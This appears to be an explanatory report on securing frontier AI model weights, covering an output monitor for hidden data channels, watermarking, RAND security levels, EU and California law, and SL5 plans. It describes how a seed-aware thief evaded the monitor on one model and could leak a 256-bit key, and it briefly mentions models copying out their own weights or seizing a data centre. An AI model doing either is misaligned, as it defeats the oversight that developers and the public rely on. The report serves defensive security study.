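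The researchers tested the monitor on four open-weight models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each test. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms.

Results were much more mixed when the thief knew the seed and could therefore find the close ties and hide data only there. The monitor caught every stream that carried about 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. Outputs from honest copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B already differed more often when there was no close tie, which made the thief harder to detect.

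Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned Rinberg and colleagues' earlier method into a simple alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. It missed every stream from the thief without the seed and went off on every honest stream in the same test. The comparison is harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues never said that one token should trigger an alarm, but it shows why they would need a rule for combining evidence. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, 250 answers of about 280 tokens each would produce about seven false flags.

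The traffic that escaped the monitor is far too slow to send a whole model's weights. If 200,000 accounts each received ten pages of text a day, at 0.03 bits per token they would together carry about 5 megabytes a day, and sending a one-terabyte model would take more than 500 years. But a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the model would need only the key. At the same rate, a 256-bit key would fit into about 13 pages of text, which is less than the monitor let through in the test.

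### Marking, scrambling and stiffening the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. The most promising was a forensic watermark, a message hidden in a copy of the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. If the weights later appeared online, the developer could prove where they came from and see which data centre they had leaked from.

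Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read the whole message after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens of text. That is a mild test, since their simulated thief used a billion tokens to repair a compressed model. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark also doesn't prevent theft or expose a thief who keeps the copy private.

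The researchers also trained a model to be harder to compress by making the rows of numbers in its weights less alike. This would lengthen a theft by only 3% to 10%, so a ten-day theft would take at most eleven days.

The third defence rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers. For example, a server could hold 2 and 6 one day and 3 and 4 the next, because only their product matters. Pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. But a thief can convert each piece to a standard arrangement. The researchers did this for one layer and got it working inside a smaller model after a few dozen training steps. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

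### How well do developers protect their weights?

Developers tend to publish their security goals but little evidence that outsiders can check. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. This goal is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as models reach more dangerous abilities, but these recommendations aren't evidence of how well Google protects its current models.

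The clearest outside estimate comes from Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards SL5. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Allowing this violates a basic requirement of SL2.

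This is one person's impression from conversations with the companies, and Thiergart's project depends on the view that they aren't ready. The impression is also a year and a half old. Developers have probably improved their security since then, but attackers now have better AI models too.

Outsiders can't easily check how well weights are protected because there is no settled standard. RAND offered its security levels as guidance and didn't intend them as a compliance test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data-centre standards don't treat weights and checkpoints as a distinct kind of critical data and lack a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft.

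Work on security standards has begun. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and a set of SL5 requirements (NIST, 2026). NIST has also published a draft analysis of AI data-centre security with recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Developers don't have to follow a draft. Until there is an agreed test and someone independent to run it, a company's claim to have reached SL3 is hard to confirm or refute.

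### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act doesn't specify a RAND level or define "adequate".

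Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report the theft of weights to the authorities, normally within five days of learning about it. The code exempts a model from its security commitments if a better one is already free to download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

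California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by publishing and following a fairly weak plan.

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but weight theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could copy an unreleased model and use it secretly for a year without triggering this requirement. The EU code is much stricter about reporting weight theft.

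The US Congress has passed no comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator for advanced AI, but all three were still proposals in early December 2026.

### Should anyone build SL5 before they need it?

The main argument for starting early is that a developer can't reach SL5 quickly, because it requires specially designed buildings, trusted suppliers and carefully vetted staff. If a secure data centre takes three years to build and the first model that needs one arrives in 18 months, that model will be exposed for 18 months.

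In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report that defined SL5, therefore proposes a national effort to reach it. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, has more than 50 participants from AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and elsewhere, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It aims to produce a technical plan and a standard. It also plans to build a prototype data centre with leading developers, and thinks the technology will be needed within one to two years (MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*).

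Thiergart argues that security is worth years of work even if free models are only months behind and stolen weights soon lose most of their value, because a rival that has caught up still has a reason to sabotage the leader. If AI systems start doing most AI research, even a short interruption could decide who stays ahead. Thiergart also wants defences against the models themselves, which might try to copy their own weights out or take control of the data centre.

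The sabotage argument is a good reason to secure the building, staff and suppliers, but a weaker reason to limit outgoing data, because those limits don't stop someone from damaging a model in place.

Supporters of SL5 acknowledge that it would be expensive and inconvenient. Thiergart says that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, that many essential technical staff aren't US citizens, and that few engineers would move to a remote desert data centre. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research too much. RAND's measures for SL5 would also put security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers might have to leave a fault unrepaired because they couldn't connect the necessary equipment to the isolated network.

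It isn't clear whether a developer could still serve customers at SL5, and Thiergart lists this as an open question. RAND's version of SL5 allows weights to leave the isolated network to serve customers, but RAND says that protecting them there will need new hardware, such as sealed devices that run a model and never release its weights. If that hardware doesn't work, the developer has to give up either SL5 security or most of its revenue.

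These objections are much stronger against running everything at SL5 today than against preparing for it. A developer could keep its present research methods and design its next data centre so that part of it can be isolated later. This would cost money, and some of the spending might prove unnecessary, but it would be far cheaper than rebuilding and wouldn't require anyone to predict exactly when a dangerous model will be developed.

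### Research know-how needs protection too

Even perfect protection for the weights would not stop a rival from stealing the methods used to create them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach from weights to these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier work and six are new.

The methods can be worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing power to match the leader. Stealing the methods would give a smaller advantage than this, because researchers publish many of their improvements.

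Limits on outgoing data can't stop an employee from talking, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. They set out five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The fourth adds strict travel policies and reviews of what employees publish. The fifth bans remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site.

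The experts consulted mostly agreed that the top levels would be effective against strong attackers and very costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the costs. Only one of the 20 workshop participants is listed as having expertise in AI research, and most of the others worked in security. Although the group was well qualified to judge how spies operate, it was poorly placed to judge how much these rules would slow down researchers who depend on combining each other's ideas.

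A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That seems a sensible compromise for now, because anyone with a large enough server can use stolen weights at once, while stolen insights are useful mainly to the few organisations that could train a leading model themselves.
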